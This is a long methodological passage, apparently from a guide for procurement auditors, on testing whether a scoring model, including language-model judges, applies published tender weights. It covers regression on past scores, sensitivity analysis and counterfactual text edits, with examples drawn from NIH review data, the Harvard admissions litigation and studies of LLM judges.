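The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government agency that funds biomedical research, has published a large study of this kind on scored applications. Its reviewers mark five criteria from 1 (best) to 9, and separately give an overall impact score, which NIH reports on a scale from 10 to 90. NIH prescribes no formula for getting from the five marks to the overall score. Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*, used regression to find out what the reviewers did in practice with 71,651 applications:

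| Criterion | Correlation with overall score | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | 0.84 | 7.6 |
| Significance | 0.68 | 3.4 |
| Innovation | 0.61 | 1.4 |
| Investigators | 0.53 | 1.0 |
| Environment | 0.44 | −0.2 |

Approach, meaning the research plan, had about 58% of the total weight and significance about 26%. Environment, meaning the laboratory and institution, had practically none. An auditor who looked only at the correlations would have thought environment mattered about half as much as approach. Environment correlates with the overall score because good laboratories have good investigators (the environment and investigator criteria correlate at 0.75) and good research plans.

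With so many applications, collinearity did little damage, and the 95% intervals extend only about 0.1 either side of each coefficient. (Eblen and colleagues write that the large sample lowered the inflation factor. Strictly, it lowers the standard error and leaves the inflation factor alone.)

R² was 0.748. Adding dozens of other facts, such as the applicant's career stage and institution, raised it only to 0.757, so about a quarter of the variation stayed unexplained. The reviewers didn't apply constant weights either. A better mark for approach improved the overall score more when significance was also good. A weighted sum can't represent that, so a buyer that had published one would break its own rule by scoring this way.

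An auditor would worry that the study's coefficients may be distorted, because reviewers gave overall scores only to the 58% of applications that their panels discussed, and these were mostly the better ones. The auditor would also worry about a halo effect, because the review panels gave the criterion marks too, and a good overall impression of an application could raise all five marks along with the overall score.

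Another common problem is that a criterion's marks vary too little to estimate its weight precisely. In *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00)*, which covers a grant for early-career researchers, the middle half of the marks for mentor and for environment spanned a single point on the nine-point scale. Halving the spread of a criterion's marks doubles the standard error of its weight, so estimating it equally well takes four times as many applications.

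### A rule-breaking model that passes

A regression can return nearly the right weights for a model that breaks the rule. Suppose the model in the example tender actually scores bids like this:

0.35 × quality + 0.30 × price + 0.20 × sustainability + 0.15 × polish

Polish is how well the bid reads, and no criterion in the call covers it. All four features have the same variance. Polish correlates with quality at 0.8, since firms with good plans tend to write them up well. No other pair of features is correlated.

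The auditor has sub-scores for the three criteria but has never measured polish, so the regression leaves it out. Because the variances are equal, polish rises by 0.8 points on average for each extra point of quality. Quality therefore collects most of the credit for it:

recovered weight of quality = 0.35 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.47

Price and sustainability come out correctly at 0.30 and 0.20. If the common variance is 1, the total variance of the scores is 0.47² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.15² × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.3590. Only the last term, 0.0081, is unexplained, so R² is 0.977.

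This model can rank the wrong bid first, even though it fits closely (in the lens model equation, G is 0.9996 and Rₛ is 0.989) and an auditor who had set a tolerance of 5 points would pass it. For example, two bids might tie on price and sustainability, with one scoring 74 on quality and 60 on polish and the other scoring 70 on both. The first wins by 2 points under the published weights, but the model scores the second 0.1 points higher.

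If the features follow bell curves, the model picks the wrong winner in about 5% of random pairs. A model that used weights of 0.47, 0.30 and 0.20 and ignored polish would do so in about 1%.

Nothing in the regression limits how much polish could matter. All the models below would produce the same three recovered weights and the same R²:

| Correlation of polish with quality | Weight on polish | True weight on quality |
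|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The better a proxy imitates a criterion, the more weight it can take without showing up.

Using the model's own sub-scores would make the test worse, because they can hide the weight given to polish. Suppose the model's quality mark is 70% real quality and 30% polish, and a spreadsheet multiplies it by 0.5. The result is the formula above, with 0.35 on quality and 0.15 on polish. A regression of the totals on the model's own marks would still return 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, with an R² of 1.

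If the auditor thinks of polish and can measure it, adding it to the regression solves the problem. An easier first step is to check whether the errors from the three-criterion regression correlate with likely proxies, such as length, reading ease or incumbency. In the example, the correlation with polish is 0.6. But if the sub-scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the model's scores also vary at random by 2 points, that correlation falls to about 0.25, and the auditor needs roughly 125 bids for a good chance of detecting it.

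### Regressions on language-model judges

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, ran such regressions on four language models that judged answers to difficult user questions. The instructions listed five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Each judge compared an answer with a reference answer on every criterion and then gave an overall verdict, all in one response. Feuer and colleagues regressed the verdicts on the five criterion scores, first as a plain weighted sum and then with curves and interactions added:

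| Judge | R², weighted sum | R², with curves and interactions | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning on | 0.46 | 0.48 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning off | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning on | 0.26 | 0.29 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning off | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 | 87.4–90.5% |

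These figures probably overstate the problem. The instructions told each judge to decide how to weight the criteria for the task at hand, so a judge that followed them wouldn't fit one set of weights across all the questions. Software also couldn't extract about 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's scores with reasoning off and recorded them as "no preference", which would lower R² on its own. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their results are weak evidence about what a buyer could get today. The method still applies directly to a model whose instructions fix the weights, and those instructions would not justify an R² of 0.1.

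Rank correlations between most pairs of criteria also exceeded 0.93, so a judge that preferred an answer's style nearly always preferred its correctness too. If five criteria all correlate with one another at 0.93, the variance inflation factor for each is about 11.5, and a regression can barely separate their weights.

The benchmark combines individual verdicts into one overall rating per competing model, using a system like the one for ranking chess players. After that step, the R² for GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.70 to 0.998. The aggregation hid irregularities in the individual verdicts, which were no more faithful than before. An auditor should therefore fit the regression to the score of each bid and never to a firm's average over many tenders.

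A more recent paper, Bhat and Varma's *What makes the whole?* (2026), found much better fits. It tested four models with three prompts on summaries, dialogues and essays, and the trait scores predicted the overall scores with R² between 0.755 and 0.934. But the models' ranking of the traits by importance had little to do with the human ranking. Kendall's tau between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from −0.07 to 0.20.

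They also deliberately damaged one trait of a text at a time. Even when the traits predicted a judge's overall score well, that score didn't necessarily change when a trait got worse.

A judge could form one general impression, report it as the overall score, and fill in four trait scores by adding random noise to it. If the trait scores correlate with one another at 0.6, regressing the overall score on them gives an R² of 0.86 and equal weights for all four traits. The weights describe the scores quite accurately, even though the judge never combined the trait scores to get the overall score.

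Rubric structure explained 17 times as much of the variation in how the judges combined traits as model choice did. A buyer that rewrites its rubric should therefore repeat the regression, even if the model stays the same.

### The Harvard regressions

A missing feature can distort the weights, but adding every feature auditors can measure can also mislead them, as a lawsuit over Harvard's admissions shows. Students for Fair Admissions, a campaign group, accused the university of penalising Asian American applicants. Each side hired an economist, and the two drew opposite conclusions from Harvard's records.

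Peter Arcidiacono, the group's expert, later published his analysis with two co-authors. Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2022), in *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions*, used logistic regression to predict admission, and reported how the coefficient for being Asian American rather than white changed as they added controls. A negative coefficient means a lower chance of admission:

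| Controls, each row adding to the last | Coefficient | Pseudo R² |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.057 | 0.08 |
| Grades and test scores | −0.434 | 0.26 |
| Race combined with gender and disadvantage | −0.565 | 0.26 |
| High school and neighbourhood | −0.378 | 0.28 |
| Harvard's ratings, except personal and overall | −0.466 | 0.56 |
| Personal rating | −0.330 | 0.60 |

(From the third row on, the coefficient is for men whom Harvard hadn't labelled disadvantaged. Pseudo R² is a measure of fit for logistic regression.)

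The two sides disagreed most sharply about the last row. Harvard's staff gave each applicant a personal rating for qualities such as likeability, courage and kindness, and Asian Americans received lower ones on average. Only about 5% of applicants got in, and being Asian American lowered an applicant's chance of admission by an average of 1.02 percentage points with that rating left out and 0.54 points with it included.

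Arcidiacono and colleagues argue that race influenced the personal rating itself, so controlling for that rating hides part of the penalty against Asian Americans. Their evidence is that Asian Americans did better than white applicants on the measured characteristics that predict a high personal rating, yet got lower ratings. They add that if courts accept such a control, an institution could discriminate simply by putting the penalty into a rating.

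David Card, Harvard's expert, replied in a report filed in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* that the personal rating is an important factor in admissions and that excluding it "is not justified". If the rating reflects real differences, for instance in what teachers wrote about applicants, leaving it out of the regression makes those differences look like an effect of race. Card also included recruited athletes and the children of alumni, whom Arcidiacono had left out, and fitted each year separately. He found a small effect that was not statistically significant.

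Economists who supported Card explained in their *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics* (2020) that regression can show a factor's impact while "holding all other factors included in the analysis" constant. The experts mostly agreed on that but disagreed about which factors to include, and comparing how well the models fit can't settle that. Adding the personal rating improved the fit from 0.56 to 0.60, but it would have improved the fit whether the rating was fair or biased, because Harvard used it either way.

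The trial judge found both approaches defensible and ruled for Harvard in 2019. The Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in 2023 because the university openly used race in admissions, so the Court didn't have to choose between the regressions.

NIH data raise the same difficulty. Eblen and colleagues found that Black applicants' overall scores were 1.4 points worse than white applicants' after controls that excluded the criterion scores, and 0.6 points worse when the controls included them. *NIH peer review*, a 2020 follow-up, concluded that criterion scores fully account for the racial gap in overall scores. That rules out bias in the last step, where reviewers turn five criterion scores into one overall score, but the criterion scores themselves could still be biased.

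In a tender, the panel's quality mark can have the same role as the personal rating. Suppose a panel has always given incumbents 8 points too many on quality, and a model has learned to do the same. If the auditor controls for the panel's marks, the coefficient on incumbency is zero and the model looks fair. If the auditor instead uses marks from assessors who couldn't tell who wrote each bid, the coefficient is 0.5 × 8 = 4 points. Leaving quality out would be no better, because incumbents often do write better plans, and a fair model would then look biased towards them.

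### When past scores are enough

Past scores can be enough to show that a model breaks the rule. Suppose price should have a weight of 0.30 and the regression estimates 0.45, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.48. The auditor first has to rule out innocent causes, chiefly noisy panel marks on criteria that correlate with price. If none of them explains the gap, the model either overweights price or rewards a hidden feature that correlates with low prices, and both break the rule.

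An auditor can safely pass a model on past scores only when the model could not have received anything except the criteria. If it receives three sub-scores and no text, the polish of the writing can't affect how it combines them, and a regression on enough varied bids will recover the weights. The auditor still has to check the sub-scores separately.

An auditor needs to run an experiment before passing a model that reads whole bids. The auditor also needs one when scores on different criteria nearly always rise and fall together, or when the files lack certain kinds of bid, such as excellent plans in clumsy prose. In an experiment, the auditor can break the correlation that distorted the regression, for example by improving a bid's prose without changing its plan.

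If the supplier has withdrawn the model version that scored the tender, the auditor can no longer run an experiment. The auditor can still report that the scores are consistent with the published weights, but cannot tell a lawful model from the one that rewards polish.

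## Vary the inputs: sensitivity analysis

Experiments are easiest when the model's inputs are numbers. Some buyers have a panel mark each bid on each criterion and pass the marks to a trained model, which returns a total. Others give a model a table of figures such as price and delivery time. Either way, the auditor can set any input to any value and see how the score changes, without finding a real bid with those values.

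Engineers call this sensitivity analysis and use it to find out which inputs drive a computer simulation, for example of a flood. The main methods differ enormously in the number of times the model has to run:

| Method | Runs for k inputs | 3 inputs | 12 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | k + 1 | 4 | 13 |
| Morris screening, 10 repetitions | 10 × (k + 1) | 40 | 130 |
| Sobol indices, samples of 1,000 | 1,000 × (k + 2) | 5,000 | 14,000 |
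| Shapley effects, samples of 1,000 | 1,000 × 2ᵏ | 8,000 | 4,096,000 |

Sensitivity analysis can also mean keeping the sub-scores fixed and changing the weights to see whether the ranking holds. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark that grades AI agents on investment banking work, tripled the weights in one rubric category at a time, and no model moved by more than one place. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Fallacies of rankings and ratings*, call this approach "invasive". They show that the University of California, San Francisco, 18th in the 2008 Shanghai ranking, could rank anywhere from 6th to 100th under other defensible choices of indicators, weights and formulas.

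That exercise tests whether the ranking is stable, not whether the model applied the prescribed weights. A bid that scores 90 on every criterion beats one that scores 60 on every criterion whatever the weights are, so the result is robust even if the model did not apply the call's weights. Bids A and B swap places when five points of weight move from price to quality, so their ranking is fragile even when a spreadsheet has applied the 50/30/20 weights exactly.

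### One input at a time

The cheapest method takes a baseline bid x, raises one input by a step h and measures the slope:

bᵢ = (f(x with xᵢ raised by h) − f(x)) ÷ h

Here f is the model's score. If the auditor raises Bid A's quality from 80 to 90 and its score rises from 72 to 77, the slope on quality is 0.5.

When the sub-scores and the total all run from 0 to 100, each slope is the recovered weight. If the total instead runs from 0 to 10, a lawful model has slopes of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and the auditor divides each by their sum to get 50/30/20. The auditor should record the sum before dividing, because slopes of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 on a 100-point total also give 50/30/20 but add up to only 0.5. In that case, half of the points are either out of reach or awarded for something other than the criteria.

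Two kinds of model need a conversion before this works. If the model returns a probability P, the auditor should measure slopes on the log-odds, ln(P ÷ (1 − P)), because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1 whatever the weights are. If the model takes price in euros, the auditor has to work out how many euros a point is worth. Under the formula 100 × lowest price ÷ own price, a firm that asks €1.25 million when the lowest price is €1 million gets 80 points, and at that price a point is worth about €15,600. Raising its price by that much should therefore lower the total by 0.3. For a firm that matches the lowest price, a point is worth about €10,000.

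Random variation matters as much here as in the weight-change test. With the same standard deviation of 2 points, a single run at each end of a 10-point step gives a slope with a standard error of 0.28, which is too imprecise to be useful. Sixteen runs at each end reduce the standard error to 0.07. A 40-point step with the same sixteen runs reduces it to 0.02, but the resulting slope is an average over the whole step and can hide variation within it.

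The method also says nothing about bids unlike the baseline. Four runs around Bid A describe the model's treatment of Bid A.

### Morris screening

The statistician Max Morris's answer was to repeat the procedure from random starting points. The auditor divides each input into levels, say 0, 20, 40 and so on up to 100, picks a random bid on that grid and moves one input by a step. From the new bid the auditor moves the next input, until every input has moved once. That takes k + 1 runs and gives one slope per input. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, pass on the advice to do this between 4 and 10 times. Each input then has two summary figures:

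- μ* is the average size of its slopes, ignoring their signs.
- σ is the standard deviation of its slopes, with their signs.

For a weighted sum, each criterion's μ* equals its weight and its σ is zero. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) explains that ignoring the signs stops positive and negative slopes from cancelling out. An auditor should also keep the ordinary average, because a model that subtracts 0.2 points for each point of sustainability has the same μ* for that criterion as a lawful model that adds 0.2.

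A large σ means that the slope changes from bid to bid. The score may respond nonlinearly to that input, or the input may interact with another one. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) point out in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* that the Morris method can't distinguish these two causes. But the method is still very useful because it needs few runs. In their test on a ten-input model of how materials behave under stress, 44 runs identified the same three leading inputs as a variance-based analysis with two million runs.

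### Testing whether the model adds up the criteria

In a weighted sum, the effect of one criterion doesn't depend on the others. A model with this property is additive, and four runs can test it for a pair of criteria. The auditor scores a bid as it stands, with the first criterion raised, with the second raised and with both raised:

interaction = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

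If the bid scores 60, then 65 with better quality and 63 with a better price, an additive model must give it 68 with both. If it scores 71, the extra three points come from the interaction between the two criteria. *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) combines this kind of test with Morris screening, which takes about a tenth of the computation of a variance-based analysis.

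If the model is a weighted sum, its score is also linear in each criterion. Testing this for one criterion takes three runs, at x − h, x and x + h, with the other criteria held fixed. The second difference, f(x + h) − 2f(x) + f(x − h), should be zero.

Suppose a model applies 50/30/20 but counts price only when quality is at least 50. Price then has a weight of 0.3 for plans that reach 50 and zero for the rest, so its average weight of 0.15 applies to no bid. Quality has no single weight either, because the point that takes a plan from 49 to 50 also adds up to 30 points for price. A buyer could publish such a rule, but a call that states only 50/30/20 doesn't allow it. The four-run test detects the rule only if the step in quality crosses 50. With steps from 60 to 70, the test returns exactly zero.

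In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) prove that regression can fail badly on scorers like this. For some scoring rules in which a better sub-score never lowers the total, the best weighted sum predicts the scores as badly as random guessing, up to a constant factor. When the sample is unbalanced, regression can also give the less important criterion the larger weight. Their algorithm assumes only that a better sub-score never lowers the total, and it departs from a linear model as far as the data justify. On Tripadvisor hotel ratings, its estimated avoidable error was up to 69% lower than that of linear regression.

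That is useful to an auditor who has only past scores. It would be a poor choice for checking whether a model penalises greener bids, because the algorithm rules out such a penalty from the start.

### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide up the variance of the scores. The first-order index, Sᵢ = V(E(y | xᵢ)) ÷ V(y), is the correlation ratio that Paruolo and colleagues applied to university rankings. The total index adds every interaction that involves the input:

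Tᵢ = E(V(y | all inputs except xᵢ)) ÷ V(y)

To estimate Sᵢ and Tᵢ, the auditor draws two random sets of N bids, A and B. For each criterion, the auditor makes a copy of A with that criterion's column taken from B, then runs the model on A, B and all the copies. A bid in A and its counterpart in the copy differ only on that criterion, so half the average squared difference between their scores estimates the numerator of Tᵢ. A bid in B and its counterpart in the copy share only that criterion, so the total variance of the scores minus half the average squared difference between this pair's scores estimates the numerator of Sᵢ.

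Estimating a single index to within 10% may take 10,000 runs of the model, according to Iooss and Lemaître. Francom and Nachtsheim needed far fewer runs because they used an emulator, a fast statistical imitation of the model. Trained on 1,000 runs, it matched the results of two million. An auditor should be wary of emulators, though, because they can smooth over the kind of threshold that breaks the rule.

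With independent inputs, the indices also test additivity. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, set out the arithmetic: for an additive model both sets of indices add up to 1, and interactions push the first-order sum below 1 and the total sum above it. (Random variation in the scores adds a little to every total index, so even a criterion the model ignores won't come out at exactly zero.)

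The test is less sensitive than it sounds. For the model that counts price only when quality reaches 50, with every sub-score drawn uniformly from 0 to 100, the first-order indices are 86% for quality, 4% for price and 6% for sustainability, which add up to 96%. Many people would attribute the missing 4% to sampling error, even though the model ignores price for half of the bids. Price's total index is a better clue because, at 7%, it is about twice the first-order index.

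If the score is a weighted sum of independent inputs with equal spreads, an auditor can also recover the weights by taking the square roots of the indices and rescaling them to add up to 100. This turns the variance shares of 66%, 24% and 11% back into weights of 50, 30 and 20. Squaring the weights removes their sign, so this method also can't distinguish a penalty from a reward.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, computed first-order indices for three small open language models that decided whether to admit university applicants. Each profile listed a grade point average (GPA), the number of strong recommendation letters, the number of campus clubs and the university:

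| Model | GPA | Letters | Clubs | University | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The study examined bias and had no prescribed weights to check. But if its estimates are accurate, interactions account for between 28% and 49% of the variance, so a recommendation letter has no single weight in any of these models. Some of this interaction may come from analysing the probability of a "yes" rather than its log-odds. The GPAs ran from 1 to 4, although the prompt described a university that admits 10% of applicants, so a good part of GPA's large share of the variance may come from the models rejecting applicants who had no realistic chance of admission.

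### Shapley effects for correlated criteria

When inputs correlate, first-order indices can add up to more than 1, as the university dean's correlation ratios did. Cyberey and colleagues also ran a credit-scoring task with real customer profiles, and for three of the four models, the five largest indices alone add up to more than 1.

Shapley effects fix the sum. They come from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint profit among partners. Let c(u) be the share of the variance that a set of criteria u accounts for, V(E(y | xᵤ)) ÷ V(y). The auditor adds the criteria one at a time, notes how much c rises when criterion i joins, and averages over every possible order:

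Shᵢ = average over all orders of [c(those before i, plus i) − c(those before i)]

Three criteria can be ordered in six ways. Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 1. SHAP, a popular tool for explaining single scores, uses the same averaging over orders. *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2020) reduced the number of blocks of runs from k! × k to 2ᵏ, or from 36 million to 1,024 for ten inputs. In *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, Iooss and Prieur (2017) used 730,000 runs on a function with three inputs, then got satisfactory results from an emulator trained on 200 runs.

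Shapley effects give credit to inputs the model doesn't use if those inputs correlate with ones it does. Iooss and Prieur show this with a model that simply returns its first input. If a second input correlates with the first at ρ, its Shapley effect is ρ² ÷ 2, or about 40% at a correlation of 0.9. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) proposed a way of sharing the variance that gives such an input nothing. Cho and Joseph have extended this measure to noisy data. In one of their examples, an input with a coefficient of 0.001 has a Shapley effect of 0.2028 and a proportional marginal effect of almost zero.

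Now suppose that in the example tender quality and sustainability correlate at 0.9, price is independent of both, and all three have equal spreads and bell-shaped distributions. Compare a lawful model with one that ignores sustainability and gives its weight to quality:

| Measure (quality / price / sustainability) | Lawful model | Model that ignores sustainability |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley effects | 46 / 16 / 38 | 50 / 16 / 34 |
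| Proportional marginal effects | 72 / 16 / 12 | 84 / 16 / 0 |
| Total Sobol indices | 8 / 16 / 1 | 16 / 16 / 0 |
| Slopes | 50 / 30 / 20 | 70 / 30 / 0 |

An auditor with only the Shapley effects could hardly tell the two apart. The slopes cost four runs and give the answer directly.

The same problem affects *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024), which proposes defining fairness as a limit on the relative importance of sensitive inputs. A bank that never looked at gender could exceed this limit just because gender correlates with income. Some people would want the measure to catch such cases, but exceeding the limit isn't evidence of what the bank's formula does with gender.

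### Unrealistic combinations

To separate correlated criteria, the auditor has to test the model on unusual bids, such as one with an excellent plan and a poor environmental record. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, object to this kind of sampling. Freely shuffling a dataset can produce retired children, or people who finished school before they were born. A model's training data contains no such cases, so its output for them is close to arbitrary. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that random forests, a common type of trained model, then seem to rely too heavily on correlated features, because many of the test inputs are far from the training data.

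Borgonovo and colleagues offer three remedies. The first shuffles only the part of an input that the other inputs can't predict. The second replaces the input with "knockoffs", artificial values that keep the original correlations. The third moves each input only within a narrow band around its real value.

The objection to testing unrealistic combinations of inputs is sound if the aim is to learn which features matter in the world. But an auditor wants to know what the model does, and under the call for bids, the same weights apply to every valid bidder. Some combinations, such as a retired child, are impossible, but a firm with a superb plan and a dismal environmental record may well submit a bid. If the model scores that bid arbitrarily, it has a fault that the auditor should report.

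Realistic sampling can also hide the weights. The total Sobol indices in the table above come from realistic sampling, and they make quality look half as important as price in a model that applies weights of 50/30/20 exactly. Cho and Joseph describe an extreme case in which a model adds two perfectly correlated inputs and both have a total index of zero. With free sampling, the index is zero only if the model doesn't depend on the input, as Borgonovo and colleagues acknowledge.

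So the auditor should leave out impossible bids, such as one priced below the tender's stated lowest price, but keep rare ones and report results on rare combinations in a separate column. Changing real bids in small steps, as in the third remedy, largely avoids the problem, and a fault found that way is hard to dismiss. The auditor can also invent the applications outright. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) gave a language model profiles with independently randomized attributes, so an ordinary regression recovered the causal effect of each attribute on the score.

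### A model that ignores quality above 80

Suppose that a model applies 50/30/20 but treats every quality mark above 80 as 80. With sub-scores drawn independently and evenly from 0 to 100, the methods report the following:

| Test | Lawful model | Capped model |
|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol indices | 66 / 24 / 11 | 61 / 27 / 12 |
| Weights from their square roots | 50 / 30 / 20 | 47.5 / 31.5 / 21 |
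| Additivity tests | Pass | Pass |
| Morris, quality, 20-point steps | μ* = 0.5, σ = 0 | μ* = 0.4, σ = 0.2 |
| Slope on quality from 70 to 80 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slope on quality from 85 to 95 | 0.5 | 0 |

The variance shares barely change, because only a fifth of the random bids have quality above 80 and the cap takes at most 10 points from any of them. An auditor who converted the shares into weights and allowed a gap of 5 points would pass this model. The additivity tests can't detect the cap, because it involves only one criterion.

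Morris screening can detect the cap, which produces a nonzero σ where σ should be zero. But each repetition has only a one-in-five chance of trying the step from 80 to 100, so ten repetitions miss the cap about 11% of the time and four miss it 41% of the time.

A contract with half of its points on quality will tend to attract good plans, and the firms with a real chance of winning may all score above 80 on quality. Suppose bid A scores 95 on quality, 70 on price and 60 on sustainability, and bid B scores 82, 72 and 60. Under the published weights, A wins by 80.5 to 74.6. Under the capped model, B wins by 73.6 to 73, because both quality scores are counted as 80 and quality has an effective weight of zero in the comparison. The model looked nearly lawful when tested on thousands of random bids, but most of those bids would have lost anyway.

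The auditor therefore has to measure slopes where awards are decided. Iooss and Prieur list a related aim, "factors mapping", among the standard uses of sensitivity analysis. It means finding which inputs push the output into a region of interest, which for a tender is the top of the ranking. The auditor can take the winner and the runner-up from each past tender and move each sub-score five points up and five points down. That takes 14 runs per tender, or 560 for forty tenders, compared with 5,000 for a set of Sobol indices. The auditor should keep the slopes separate for each tender, because an average over all forty could hide a cap that affected only six.

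The auditor can add a useful run by giving the runner-up the winner's quality mark and leaving the rest of its bid unchanged. In the example, the mark rises from 82 to 95 (or falls from 95 to 82 if the auditor starts from the capped model's winner). The total should change by 6.5 points, but the capped model's total doesn't change.

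## Edit the applications: counterfactual tests for proxies

When a model reads whole bids, an auditor has to test each criterion by editing the text, because there is no separate "quality" input to set to 90. The auditor makes a counterfactual edit to a real bid, rewriting only the passages that bear on one criterion, and measures how much the score changes.

The idea comes from research on discrimination in hiring. In a correspondence audit, a researcher writes résumés that are equally good for the job but differ in a signal such as the applicant's name, sends them to employers and compares the replies. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces the method to a 2004 experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. These tests are much easier to run on language models than on employers, because a researcher can give a model the same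 résumé fifty times. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of fictitious Black and white applicants for 6,006 real job postings.

Hiring audits mostly vary features that should have no weight. To check prescribed weights, an auditor also needs edits that should change the score by a known amount.

### Editing one criterion

For the example tender, the test goes like this:

1. Pick real bids from the population in the written claim, including weak plans, excellent plans and some newcomers' bids.
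2. Write a second version of each bid with more or less evidence for one criterion. To raise quality in a cleaning contract, the auditor might add a named supervisor, a two-hour limit for replacing absent staff and a monthly inspection.
3. Have experts mark both versions on every criterion without knowing which is the original.
4. Have the model score each version many times, in random order and in separate calls.
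5. Add up the score changes across all the bids and divide by the total change in the experts' marks for that criterion.

If the experts raise a plan's score from 60 to 80, a model that applies the prescribed weight of 0.5 raises the total score by 10 points (10 ÷ 20 = 0.5).

Dividing the total score gain by the total gain in the experts' marks gives a more reliable weight than averaging a separate ratio for each bid. Suppose one bid gains 6 points for an edit that the experts value at 15, and another gains 5 points for an edit that they value at 5. The ratios are 0.4 and 1.0, which average 0.7, but the sums give 11 ÷ 20 = 0.55. Small changes in the experts' marks make the separate ratios erratic. In the sums, random marking errors tend to cancel out, so they don't lower the estimated weight as they do in a regression.

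Each expert should see only one version of a given bid, because anyone who reads both will spot the edit. The random order protects the test if the supplier updates the model halfway through. The scoring instructions must also stay identical. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025, *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*) found that reordering the score descriptions in a rubric, or replacing the digits 1 to 5 with letters, changed how well a model's scores agreed with reference scores.

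Some scorers return a ranking instead of a score. To test one, the tester replaces the original bid with the edited one and ranks it against the same rivals. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) used this method with CVs, putting one altered CV at a time into a pool of candidates and holding the others' scores fixed. Under a relative price formula, however, editing one bid's price can also change its rivals' scores.

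The auditor should make edits that improve a plan and edits that weaken it, because a model that caps quality at 80 changes its score for an excellent plan only when the plan gets much worse.

### The hidden-polish model again

Paired edits catch the model that passed the regression, where its hidden weight on polish made a weight of 0.35 on quality look like 0.47. Editing separates the two features:

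| Edit | Quality | Polish | Score | Apparent weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better plan, same prose | +20 | 0 | +7.0 | 0.35 on quality |
| Same plan, better prose | 0 | +20 | +3.0 | 0.15 on polish |
| Better plan and better prose | +20 | +16 | +9.4 | 0.47 on quality |

Quality has 15 points too little, and polish has 15 points where the law allows none.

In the last row, a careless editor improved the plan but also polished the writing, raising polish by 0.8 points for each point of quality, as in the real bids. The experiment then gives the same wrong answer as the regression. If the experts also score polish, the auditor can correct the estimate by subtracting the effect of polish: 9.4 − 0.15 × 16 = 7.0.

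### Placebo edits

An edit that should change nothing is a placebo edit. Each likely proxy needs its own, and each has a typical way of going wrong:

| Feature | Edit | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Make the same commitments in 30% more words | New details slip in |
| Polish | Correct the grammar and smooth the sentences | "We may" turns into "we will" |
| Bidder's name | Replace a well-known firm's name with an invented one | Staff names still identify the firm |
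| Incumbency | Remove mentions of the current contract | Experience may be a published criterion |
| Formatting | Turn bullet points into paragraphs | Figures get lost |
| AI-written prose | Have a model rewrite a plan that a person wrote | The model also corrects mistakes |

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, used both kinds of edit on 133 papers from AI conferences. Some edits damaged a paper's reasoning, for example by turning "outperforms text-only baselines" into "outperforms all existing models". Others only introduced spelling mistakes, switched between active and passive voice, or changed the layout. The two kinds altered similar amounts of text, which matters because a model might react to any large change. Dycke and Gurevych ran the resulting 931 edited papers through 12 automated reviewing systems.

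No system's scores, tone or number of comments on soundness changed significantly more after edits that broke the reasoning than after cosmetic ones. On a combined measure, the gap between the two kinds of edit was at most 0.126 standard deviations. The gap was 1.702 for a simulated reviewer that always reported the flaw and lowered its score, so the test could have detected a reaction.

This is a bad result for those systems, but it doesn't show that they gave soundness a weight of zero. Nobody marked how many points each flaw should have taken off, so the weight can't be calculated. Many of the flaws were also subtle. When human checkers judged whether an edit had harmed a paper's soundness, their agreement was only 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models tested, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, are also much less capable than those a buyer can get now.

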